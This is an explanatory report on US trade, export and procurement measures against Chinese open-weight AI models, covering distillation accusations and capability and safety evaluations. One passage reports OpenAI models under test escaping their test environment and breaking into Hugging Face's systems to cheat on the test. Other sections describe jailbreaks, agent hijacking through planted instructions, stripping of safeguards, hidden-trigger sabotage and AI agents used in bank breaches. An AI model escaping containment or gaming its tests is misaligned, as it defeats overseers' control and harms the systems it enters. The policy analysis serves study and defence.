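# Trade measures against foreign open-weight AI models and their effects on competition and safety

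## What are foreign open-weight models, and why has trade policy turned to them?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its trained parameters, so that anyone can download, modify and run it. A closed model stays on the computers of its developer or a licensed host, and customers' programs send it requests through an API, an interface that meters use for payment. Anthropic's Claude models and nearly all of OpenAI's are closed. By 2026 the strongest open-weight models came from Chinese companies, chiefly DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen family), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Zhipu (which also trades as Z.AI). American businesses adopted them because they were cheap and good. Since early 2025 US officials and members of Congress have responded with measures mostly from trade and procurement law: blacklists, purchasing bans, duties, and subsidies for American rivals.

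### Weights, hosts and derivatives

A model's weights, or parameters, are the very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model's outputs come close to what its developer wants. Anyone with the file of weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. The file can be very large. Ji and Pedone's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* gives Moonshot's figure for its Kimi K3 model as 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, that is 2.8 terabytes, far more than any single AI chip holds in memory, so running the model requires owning or renting a rack of such chips.

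Most users don't handle the weights themselves. A company with its own servers can download them and keep every request in-house, but others pay a host, a company that runs the model on its own computers and sells access. The host may well be American. A third group trains the model further on its own data, compresses it, or merges it with another model, then ships the resulting derivative model inside a product under a new name. For example, Cursor, a popular coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi, according to a news report that Slashdot relayed.

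People can also use the developer's own app or API, which sends their data to the developer, as with a closed model. Much of the early debate over DeepSeek was about this kind of use, because DeepSeek's servers are in China. An American firm that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own machines sends no data to DeepSeek, though it may have other concerns about the model.

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) starts from the point that a developer loses control of a model by publishing its weights. Once someone has downloaded a copy, the developer cannot cut off their access, monitor for misuse or withdraw the model, as it could with a closed model. Users can also train away the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests.

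Distillation is the other technique at the centre of the dispute. A developer sends a large number of prompts to a strong model, collects the answers (and, where possible, the written reasoning behind them), and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It never obtains the stronger model's weights. Laboratories routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. US officials object to distillation without permission, through accounts that break the model owner's terms of use. An outsider will struggle to tell from the finished weights whether the distillation was permitted.

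### How widely people use them

Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, found that Alibaba's Qwen models had the largest ecosystem on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, with over 100,000 derivatives (models built from them) as of March 2026. This is a worldwide count of uploaded models, which includes abandoned experiments and excludes anything a company keeps on its own servers. It is good evidence that developers like to build on Qwen, but a poor measure of how many people use the results.

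Other common measures also have gaps. Download totals count how often a file is fetched, so an automated system may add hundreds of downloads while a bank that serves millions of customers may add only one. Routing platforms, which pass developers' requests on to many hosts, publish each model's share of the tokens they carry (a token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which hosts bill). These shares differ from market shares, though commentators often treat them as the same. Developers who use a router are shopping around, so they are more likely than most to pick a cheap model. The figures also leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and anyone running downloaded weights. Because Chinese models are cheap, their share of spending is smaller than their share of tokens. Company surveys reach some of the missing users, but managers can only report the models they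 know about, and suppliers do not always disclose which models their products use.

The firmest evidence that American companies use Chinese open-weight models comes from a few named firms. The House Committee on Homeland Security, in a joint investigation with the House Select Committee on China, examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company behind Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the three used these models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. Three examples cannot give a rate of adoption. The committees concluded that use was already widespread across the American economy, but they also found that much of it was hard to track, which makes the first conclusion less certain.

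### From DeepSeek to Kimi K3

DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, setting off a panic in US markets. The first official responses dealt with the app and website. On 11 February Virginia became the third state, after Texas and New York, to bar DeepSeek from government devices, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). In April the House Select Committee on China concluded that the website and app were a direct channel for gathering Americans' private data, CyberScoop reported.

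The same year, an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign parties that US suppliers may not serve without a licence. The Trump administration then held back the listings to avoid friction with Beijing. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) summarises the Reuters report that made this public in June 2026. A senior State Department official had told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence operations, an allegation unrelated to the price of its models or whether they were copied.

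Distillation became the main complaint in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling their models on a large scale. In April Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made a similar accusation in a memo. He argued that distillation let foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Six days later the two House committees opened their investigation.

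Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and described it as competitive with Claude Fable 5, which Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, called the most advanced model widely available at the time. K3 took first place on Arena's leaderboard for front-end code. Moonshot promised to release the weights on 27 July. Until then, no outside developer could inspect the model or run it independently, as Axios noted in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

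On 22 July, while K3's weights were still unpublished, Kratsios wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop the model (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). He and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened action against Chinese developers. The White House still defended open weights in general, and Kratsios called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggested this distinction could allow action against Chinese companies without broad restrictions on open models.

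Moonshot denied the charge, and some researchers doubted it. China's commerce ministry also rejected it, in a statement that CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but also argued that distillation is common in both countries, which is somewhat at odds with the denial.

The fullest public statement of the American case came on 8 September, in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies, which handle signals intelligence, civilian cybersecurity and federal policing, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The methods they described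 were grey-market proxies ("transfer stations") that get round regional blocks, premium subscriptions bought in bulk and shared among developers, and systems that switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. They said Moonshot had extracted significant Fable 5 data to train K3. They also called DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

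The methods are plausible and the agencies can see things that outsiders cannot, but their lists need some caution. They date DeepSeek's extraction for R1 and V3 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet the source models they name include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, long after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then the dates are wrong.

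Anthropic made Fable 5 generally available on 9 June, only 37 days before K3's launch (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). A model of K3's size takes months to train, so Fable's outputs can have entered only the last stages. Developers typically sharpen skills such as software engineering and mathematics in those stages, and these are among the skills the agencies say Moonshot distilled. So the accusation may well be true even if Fable explains only a modest part of what K3 can do. The stronger claim, that distillation is the core of Chinese developers' strategy, has to rest on the longer campaigns against earlier American models.

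### The House report

The two committees published their joint report on 20 November 2026. In the foreword, the chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compare the models to Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment. Small American carriers kept buying that equipment after a 2012 congressional warning, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen concede that the comparison understates the difficulty, because a company can find a radio on a tower, but users can download a model, adapt it, rename it and pass it on in other products.

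The report has five findings:

1. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of that use is hard to trace.
2. Cost, customisation and near-frontier performance drive adoption, and the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes at the same price and performance.
3. Much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and American firms help to supply the training data.
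4. Open release is a deliberate state-backed strategy to create dependence, and Chinese developers have begun to charge for it.
5. The risks grow as the models become more capable, and ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how they behave.

On the fourth, the chairmen point to new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and to reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. Restricting access would fit badly with a strategy of spreading the models as widely as possible, although it could follow once customers depend on them. On the fifth, they cite a Zhipu model that an American developer judged comparable at building cyber exploits to a model Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier.

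The 12 recommendations fall into five groups. The committees want the government to build an American alternative, find out which models are running where, share threat information and strengthen defences, penalise illicit extraction, and set lasting rules with allies. To track the models, they propose a provenance standard and an "AI bill of materials" listing a product's components. They would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions of critical infrastructure. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies think tank, told Smalley that the report matters because it explains what the United States risks by not competing seriously in low-cost open models.

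### What is in force, and what is only proposed

As of early December 2026, the main federal measure against a Chinese open-weight developer's products is an order that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued on 24 July under a 2018 supply-chain law. The government published it only on 20 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026), civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek products and remove them, along with third-party products that use DeepSeek implementations, or apply for an exception. Mullin cited data reaching China and possible malware or other flaws in the models, but not distillation. The order does not restrict private use, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). China's commerce ministry nonetheless described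 it as a move against Chinese AI companies in general, as Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports. A December 2025 law already covers DeepSeek in the intelligence community's national security systems, and several states have their own device bans.

Other measures target the developers' supplies. Zhipu is on the Entity List but still publishes strong models. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim final rule that restricts sales of AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under US arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The House Select Committee on China says the rule is meant to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).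 Washington also sanctioned five Chinese companies in October, but in a separate case over the alleged theft of trade secrets by a former Google engineer (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026).

The other measures have only been proposed or threatened. The DeepSeek listing remains on hold. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) found in mid-October that the government had not blacklisted any developer over distillation. The House recommendations are not binding. Outside government systems, American companies may still download and host these models and build products on them.

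### Four aims that get mixed together

Officials defend these measures on grounds of security, intellectual property, market share and safety, often in the same speech, but a measure can help with one of these without helping with another.

A purchasing ban could be enough for security, if security means protecting particular systems from spying, hidden flaws or pressure from a supplier. The ban works if those systems stop using the models, even if start-ups continue to use them.

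A measure meant to protect intellectual property needs a different test, which is whether it reduces unauthorised extraction or makes it less profitable. Barring American firms from using K3 might reduce Moonshot's revenue, but it would not close any fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's changes in October, which Zhou describes, address the problem more directly by making the model's reasoning harder to extract. Intellectual property would also give no grounds for restricting a Chinese model developed without distillation.

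Market share is the aim officials state least openly. Measures meet this aim if American developers sell more, but that gain has to be weighed against the higher prices their customers pay. When K3 appeared, one observer told Axios that the heads of American labs would hardly lobby Washington against open-weight models unless they saw a serious competitor. The labs' commercial interest doesn't make the security arguments wrong, but it is a reason to check them separately.

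Safety, meaning fewer people able to do serious harm with a capable model, is the hardest of the four goals to reach with a trade measure, because those people live all over the world and ignore procurement rules. The chairmen cite breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks in September and October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. No American purchasing rule would have affected that attacker, and an equally capable American open-weight model, the committees' first recommendation, would not make such an attack harder.

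## How dangerous are these models compared with others?

People who call Chinese open-weight models dangerous may mean any of three things, and trade measures affect each differently. The first is misuse, which American purchasing rules do little to prevent because anyone in the world can download a capable model. The second is that the model itself behaves badly, for instance by writing flawed code, slanting its answers or obeying instructions that a stranger has planted in an email. This harms the firm that adopted the model, so a purchasing ban can prevent it. The third is that customers' data reaches China, which depends on whose computers run the model.

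### Data goes to the host

The worry about data is the simplest to address, because nothing goes back to the developer when a firm runs the weights on its own machines. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, lists this benefit. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the standards agency NIST, downloaded the Chinese models' weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, without using the developers' APIs, for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

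A firm that rents a foreign open-weight model from an American host must trust that host, and a customer of a closed American model has to send its prompts to the lab that made the model. A self-hosted model with internet access could still send files out if someone has tricked or trained it to, but the firm's ordinary network controls can block this.

### How far they trail

In July 2026, AISI published its first public estimate of the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models, putting it at four to seven months. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

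AISI used two kinds of test. The narrow tasks check single skills, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Each model got five attempts at each of 70 tasks, which ranged from those a data analyst might manage to those requiring ten years in the field. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex from four months earlier. The cyber ranges are simulated networks in which the model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. The attack on one range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on this range as Opus 4.5 from November 2025, which gives the seven-month end of the estimated gap.

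AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because they come from a small set of ranges. The results also do not show whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long plan. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be a little smaller. The models differed much more in cost than in ability. At list prices, a full run on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an attacker could buy about seventy of its runs for the price of one with Opus.

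To compare models on a common scale, CAISI assumes that model *i* succeeds at task *j* with probability *p* = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty and σ is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI fitted this formula to results from 35 models on 15 benchmarks to give each model a single score for general ability. It measures the gap as the time since an American model first reached a similar score. On the published scale, 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten, so if one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger solves it about 91% of the time.

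By May, CAISI (2026) had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in general ability. In July it found GLM-5.2 similar in general ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in hacking to Opus 4.6, which was four months older. CAISI and AISI therefore agree about GLM-5.2's hacking ability, and both gaps fit the four to eight months that AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives for open models in general.

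Defenders can use the gap in months to judge how long they have to prepare, but even a short gap can mean a wide difference in ability if the best models have just improved sharply. CAISI's percentage scores compare GLM-5.2 with three closed American models. Mythos Preview is the model Anthropic withheld from general release in April.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
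|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building exploits for browser flaws) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

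GLM-5.2 roughly ties the best American models on the science questions, which are public and which every strong model now mostly answers correctly. On PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, it scores about half as high as they do. Zhipu had described its model's coding as between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on the private test. Buyers who rely on published scores will probably overrate these models, and so will officials who use those scores to warn Congress.

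Kimi K3 narrowed the gap somewhat. The two institutes tested it together in July, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. In UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench against 24% for GLM-5.2, which had scored 21% in CAISI's earlier run. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models finished in six or seven. But K3 did not manage to run code of its choice on the target with any of the 41 browser flaws, while the strongest models did so with 20 on average. The institutes switched off the American models' outer filters for these tests, so the scores measure ability and not what an ordinary customer could get.

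AISI had warned that it could not predict from its figures whether open models would repeat the leap that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Some evidence soon came. On 14 August Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 and warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Zhipu tested the model with vetted security partners during that time, then released the weights under the permissive MIT licence, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had meanwhile warned publicly about open models with such skills.

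According to the House Committee on Homeland Security, NIST has called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date. The committee's report also includes a stronger claim, that the model builds exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, but this comes from an American competitor with an interest in the answer. If the competitor is right, defenders had about five months between the first closed model with this ability and one that anyone could download, which is within AISI's range.

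### Refusals, and how long they last

A model that can build an exploit may still refuse to. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests in which CAISI stated a malicious purpose, even when CAISI added a jailbreak, a prompt designed to stop a model from refusing. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, where it worked step by step as an agent and was not told of any criminal purpose. K3's safeguards did not stop it in the joint tests either. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the Claude and GPT models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored only willingness and detail on these questions, so some of the answers may have been wrong.

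In these refusal tests, CAISI ran the American models with their companies' filters and GLM-5.2 without any, as a firm that downloads it would. The comparison fairly reflects what users encounter, but it cannot separate the effect of Chinese origin from that of open weights, because all the American models in it were closed.

The House committees estimate that stripping the safeguards from open weights costs a few thousand dollars in computing. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, cybersecurity analyst Uren (2026) cites research from May that found the process quick and easy. CAISI therefore treats its refusal results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse a model. The cost and ease of removing safeguards do not depend on the country where the model was made.

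### The South Korean bank breaches

Between late September and early October 2026, an intruder broke into several South Korean financial firms. By 6 October the breaches had exposed data on at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). Three days later, Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026) counted at least nine banks as targets, though not all of them lost data. Shinhan Bank reported about 25,000 affected customers, Yegaram Savings Bank about 40,000, and KB Kookmin Bank 119.

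The intruder took names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits. In *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*, Lee (2026) quotes experts who say the intruder got in through supporting networks, which banks protect less well than their core systems. Lee also compares the damage with that from a breach at the retailer Coupang a year earlier, which affected 33 million people. The loss of confidence may have done more damage than the theft. Demand deposits at the five largest banks fell from 675.5 trillion won to 655.4 trillion in 11 days, according to Park (2026) in *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks*, although these balances also change when people get paid and pay bills.

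The security firm CrowdStrike traced the attacks to a server running ARTEX, a free tool that a Chinese security engineer published on GitHub this year. ARTEX searches networks for weaknesses using whichever language model its user connects, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. Coker (2026) reports in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* that the intruder mainly used DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. The intruder also ran Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and the American Grok 4.6 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and asked Claude to help find buyers for the stolen data. The toolkit was therefore partly American, although the House chairmen present the case as a warning about Chinese models.

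Nobody has firmly identified the intruder. CrowdStrike assessed with moderate confidence that it was a financially motivated Chinese speaker, citing the Chinese-made tool and prompts written in Chinese. In one session the person asked Claude Code to draft a CV, which gave a location in Guangdong province, but they first entered a birth date that would make them 19 this year and then gave their age as 26 (Lee, 2026, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*). Lim Jong-in, a professor of information security at Korea University, argued that human hackers would have needed weeks or months for attacks on this scale. He warned against blaming China on the basis of a Chinese-language tool, since anyone can download such models and modify them.

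The breaches show most clearly that a person with AI agents can try to break into many poorly defended systems in a few days. Whether openness made a difference depends on how the intruder accessed DeepSeek's model. The company could have cut off an intruder who paid for its own API, as Anthropic or xAI could, but nobody could have cut off one who ran the weights themselves.

CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a second case, in which a more experienced group of Chinese spies, in existence since 2021, used the same tool with DeepSeek and another commercial model. According to Cornelißen's *ARTEX* (2026), they targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days from 17 October, and CrowdStrike confirmed intrusions at nine. CrowdStrike thinks the group adopted ARTEX to gain access faster, not to pursue a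 new mission. Spies working for Beijing could presumably get a Chinese model whether or not its developer had published the weights, so this case is less informative about open release than the bank breaches are.

### An attack that closed models would not analyse

In July, American models broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. According to Uren, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several of its models, including one it had not released, with their safeguards turned off. The models escaped their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to cheat on the test.

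To find out what had happened, Hugging Face had to give an AI model the attackers' real commands and exploit code. The leading closed models blocked the requests because their makers could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware, and no sensitive data left its systems. Its analysis agents went through more than 17,000 recorded events, rebuilt the timeline and worked out which credentials the intruders had touched, in hours instead of the usual days.

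GLM-5.2 was useful here because of the same behaviour that worries CAISI. The model helps with exploit work unless the user states a harmful purpose, and an investigator's request looks much like an attacker's. A closed lab could serve defenders by verifying who they are and loosening its filters for them. Until it does so quickly enough for someone responding to an incident, an open model will be the practical choice for firms like Hugging Face, and taking it away would also weaken security.

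### Behaviour that harms the adopter

The evidence that Chinese models serve their own users worse is mixed and has shifted. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI and Anthropic models on 19 measures. The American models did better on most, and CAISI found security weaknesses and built-in censorship in DeepSeek's models, according to a Longterm Wiki summary. By July 2026, GLM-5.2 had done better on one important weakness, agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads while working. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded against it. It also resisted automated attacks for longer than other open models, though not for as long as the closed American ones. Developers therefore seem able to fix poor resistance to hijacking, wherever they are based.

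Politically shaped behaviour is more specific to China. CrowdStrike researchers found that DeepSeek's R1 model wrote weaker, more vulnerable code, and CryptoPolitan reported that the researchers traced the problem to political directives. The fault could be an unintended result of political training, but customers would still ship the bad code. R1 dates from January 2025, and later models may not share the fault.

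Deliberate sabotage is harder to test for. A developer could train a model to misbehave only on a rare cue, such as the name of a particular company, and a benchmark that never includes the cue would miss it. The House committees raise this possibility, which is serious for a power grid or a defence contractor. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 covers ability, hijacking and refusals but does not search for hidden cues, so it gives no evidence either way. Open weights make checking somewhat easier, because adopters can run as many private tests as they like and researchers can examine the model's inner workings, which a closed model's customers cannot do.

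### Chinese origin or open weights?

The Chinese models differ from American open-weight models in misuse risk mainly because they are more capable. CAISI judged that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model from any country when it was released. OpenAI has also published weights, for its gpt-oss family, and neither company can recall copies. Closed-weight models can cause harm too. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health statistics portal in June.

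US officials also argue that a model's origin matters because of distillation. Michael Kratsios claimed in his April memo that copying American models lets developers deliberately strip out their security protocols, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). This is partly true, since a distilled copy does not come with the filters and monitoring around the original. But the copy's developer can train it to refuse, and Zhipu, one of the companies that US agencies accuse of distillation, evidently did so to some extent with GLM-5.2. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI describes millions of interactions with American models, according to MeriTalk, but contains no test of how dangerous the resulting models are.

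CAISI would need to test Chinese and American open models of similar ability, on the same servers and without added filters, to separate the effect of a model's origin from the effect of its openness. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 compares the model's safeguards with those of other Chinese open models and closed American models, but not with those of any American open model. The gap in biology refusals between GLM-5.2 and the American models could therefore come from Zhipu's choices, from the rules it works under in China, or from the missing filters.

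## What can blacklisting and bans do to a file that is already public?

Suppose an American company has downloaded Kimi K3 and runs it on servers rented from an American cloud provider. The company pays Moonshot nothing and sends it no data. Most of the measures US officials have discussed would leave the company's copy working and legal. They would have more effect on dealings with Moonshot, sales to the government, and the availability of American hosts.

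| Measure | What it would mean for the company | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List designation of Moonshot | It may keep and use the file, but may not supply Moonshot with US goods, software or unpublished technology | Threatened; Zhipu is listed, and DeepSeek's listing is on hold |
| IEEPA sanctions on Moonshot | It may not pay Moonshot or contract with it; a ban on the file itself would meet a legal exemption | Threatened |
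| ICTS order | It could lose American hosts and the right to resell, and perhaps the right to use K3 | None issued against a model developer |
| Federal procurement ban | It could not sell products built on K3 to the agencies covered | One order in force, against DeepSeek; wider bans proposed in Congress |
| Disclosure rule | It might have to announce on its website that it uses K3 | Under discussion in the administration |
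| Official warnings | It has no new legal duty, but more reason to worry about contracts and reputation | In use |

### The Entity List

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the Entity List. Anyone who wants to send a listed party anything covered by US export rules needs a licence first, and BIS usually refuses. The rules cover American goods, software and technical information, along with some foreign products that depend on them. If BIS listed Moonshot, a dealer could not ship it servers, a software firm could not sell it an engineering program, and our company could not email it unpublished design notes.

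Downloading K3, by contrast, brings a file into the United States, so there is no export to license. Sending the weights abroad again would not normally need a licence either, because the export rules generally exclude software and technology that anyone can obtain and pass on freely (Stout, 2026). Stout also points out in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that a listing does not stop an American from downloading a public model.

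The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025. CAISI, which is part of the same department, still downloaded GLM-5.2 for its tests.

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created an export-control category for model weights, but it required licences only for the weights of certain advanced closed models. BIS announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally removed the category in November 2026.

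Controls have far more effect on a hosted model than on a public file. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide, as Khawam recounts. Moonshot cannot disable copies of K3 that people have already downloaded.

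Ordinary dealings with a listed developer are harder to judge:

- **Paying for a licence.** The Entity List restricts what people supply to a listed party, and money is not one of the goods, software or technology that the export rules cover. The company could therefore pay Moonshot for a commercial licence, although its bank might ask questions.
- **Reporting a bug.** A report on a public website counts as published information, so it needs no export licence. A private report containing the company's own unpublished code or test data could count as an export of technology.
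- **Contributing code.** The same distinction applies. Posting an improvement for everyone is generally fine, while sending Moonshot an unreleased program that makes K3 run faster would probably need an export licence.
- **Using Moonshot's own API.** Buying the service is not an export, but a prompt that contains confidential engineering documents might be one.

The exclusion for published software also depends on people being free to redistribute the file. Some recent Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. If a developer went further and limited who could redistribute its weights, it would be less clear that the weights were published in the legal sense.

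When companies are unsure what a rule covers, they often stop more than the law requires. After the Commerce Department blacklisted Huawei in 2019, the engineering society IEEE barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers, then lifted the ban within days when the department clarified the rules.

### Sanctions under IEEPA

IEEPA sanctions would do more damage to Moonshot because they restrict both sales to it and purchases from it. If the president declares an emergency over a foreign threat, the Treasury can freeze a company's American assets and forbid Americans from doing business with it. The company in our example could not buy a commercial licence, pay for support or use Moonshot's API. Foreign banks would probably avoid Moonshot too, for fear of losing access to dollars.

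On 22 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations were possible responses to distillation that amounted to theft. By 20 November officials had not punished Chinese AI companies over distillation, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

A ban on the file itself would run into a limit that Congress added to IEEPA in 1988 and widened in 1994. The president may not use the law to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials in any format. The statute's examples include publications, films, photographs and compact discs.

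Courts considered this limit after President Trump used IEEPA against TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, in August 2020. The Commerce Department then listed forbidden transactions, starting with new downloads from app stores. In September a federal judge in Washington blocked the download ban, and in October a judge in Philadelphia blocked the wider restrictions at the request of three people who made videos for the app. Both judges said the restrictions would cut off the exchange of videos and other informational materials, rejecting the government's argument that it was regulating business transactions rather than what people said. President Biden withdrew the orders in 2021, before any appeals court ruled on the question.

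Nobody knows whether the exemption covers model weights. The argument for covering them is that weights are a file of numbers that people copy and study, and researchers publish them much as they publish papers. The argument against is that weights are also a working part of a machine, and users run them for what they do, not for what they express. The TikTok cases, by contrast, concerned videos, which are plainly expression. The Treasury has also read the exemption narrowly in its sanctions on other countries, limiting it to works that already exist. On that reading, the company could download K3 as it stands but could not commission Moonshot to adapt it.

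Congress can get round the problem by passing a new law, as it did with TikTok in 2024. The Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025, relying mainly on the government's concern that the app collected Americans' data for a company under Chinese control. That concern would not easily apply to a self-hosted K3, so Congress would need other evidence, such as proof of hidden behaviour in the model.

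### ICTS orders

The ICTS rules come closest to giving the government power over the use of a foreign model. They are based on a 2019 executive order that lets the Commerce Department prohibit Americans from acquiring, installing, dealing in or using information technology from foreign adversaries when it finds an undue risk.

The US Commerce Department first used its power to prohibit a company's products in June 2024, against the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky. It barred new sales to Americans from 20 July and software updates from 29 September, but did not penalise people who kept using the program. Such penalties were hardly necessary, because antivirus software without updates soon stops recognising new threats.

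The same treatment would affect K3 far less. Users would not get later versions, but the weights they already have need no contact with Moonshot and will work next year exactly as they do today.

An ICTS order could still greatly restrict the commercial market for K3. The Commerce Department could forbid American hosts from selling access to the model, forbid software firms from building it into products, and require American websites such as Hugging Face to take the files down. Hosts that advertise K3 by name would be easy to find, but a private copy on a rented server would be harder to find because it looks to the cloud provider like any other customer's workload. To enforce a ban on use, the government would need cloud providers to inspect what their customers run or companies to report themselves. Copies would also remain on websites outside the United States.

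These orders are issued under IEEPA, so a ban on the file would face the same exemption for informational materials. Stout concludes that restrictions on services and transactions are the most likely to survive in court.

### Procurement bans and derivative models

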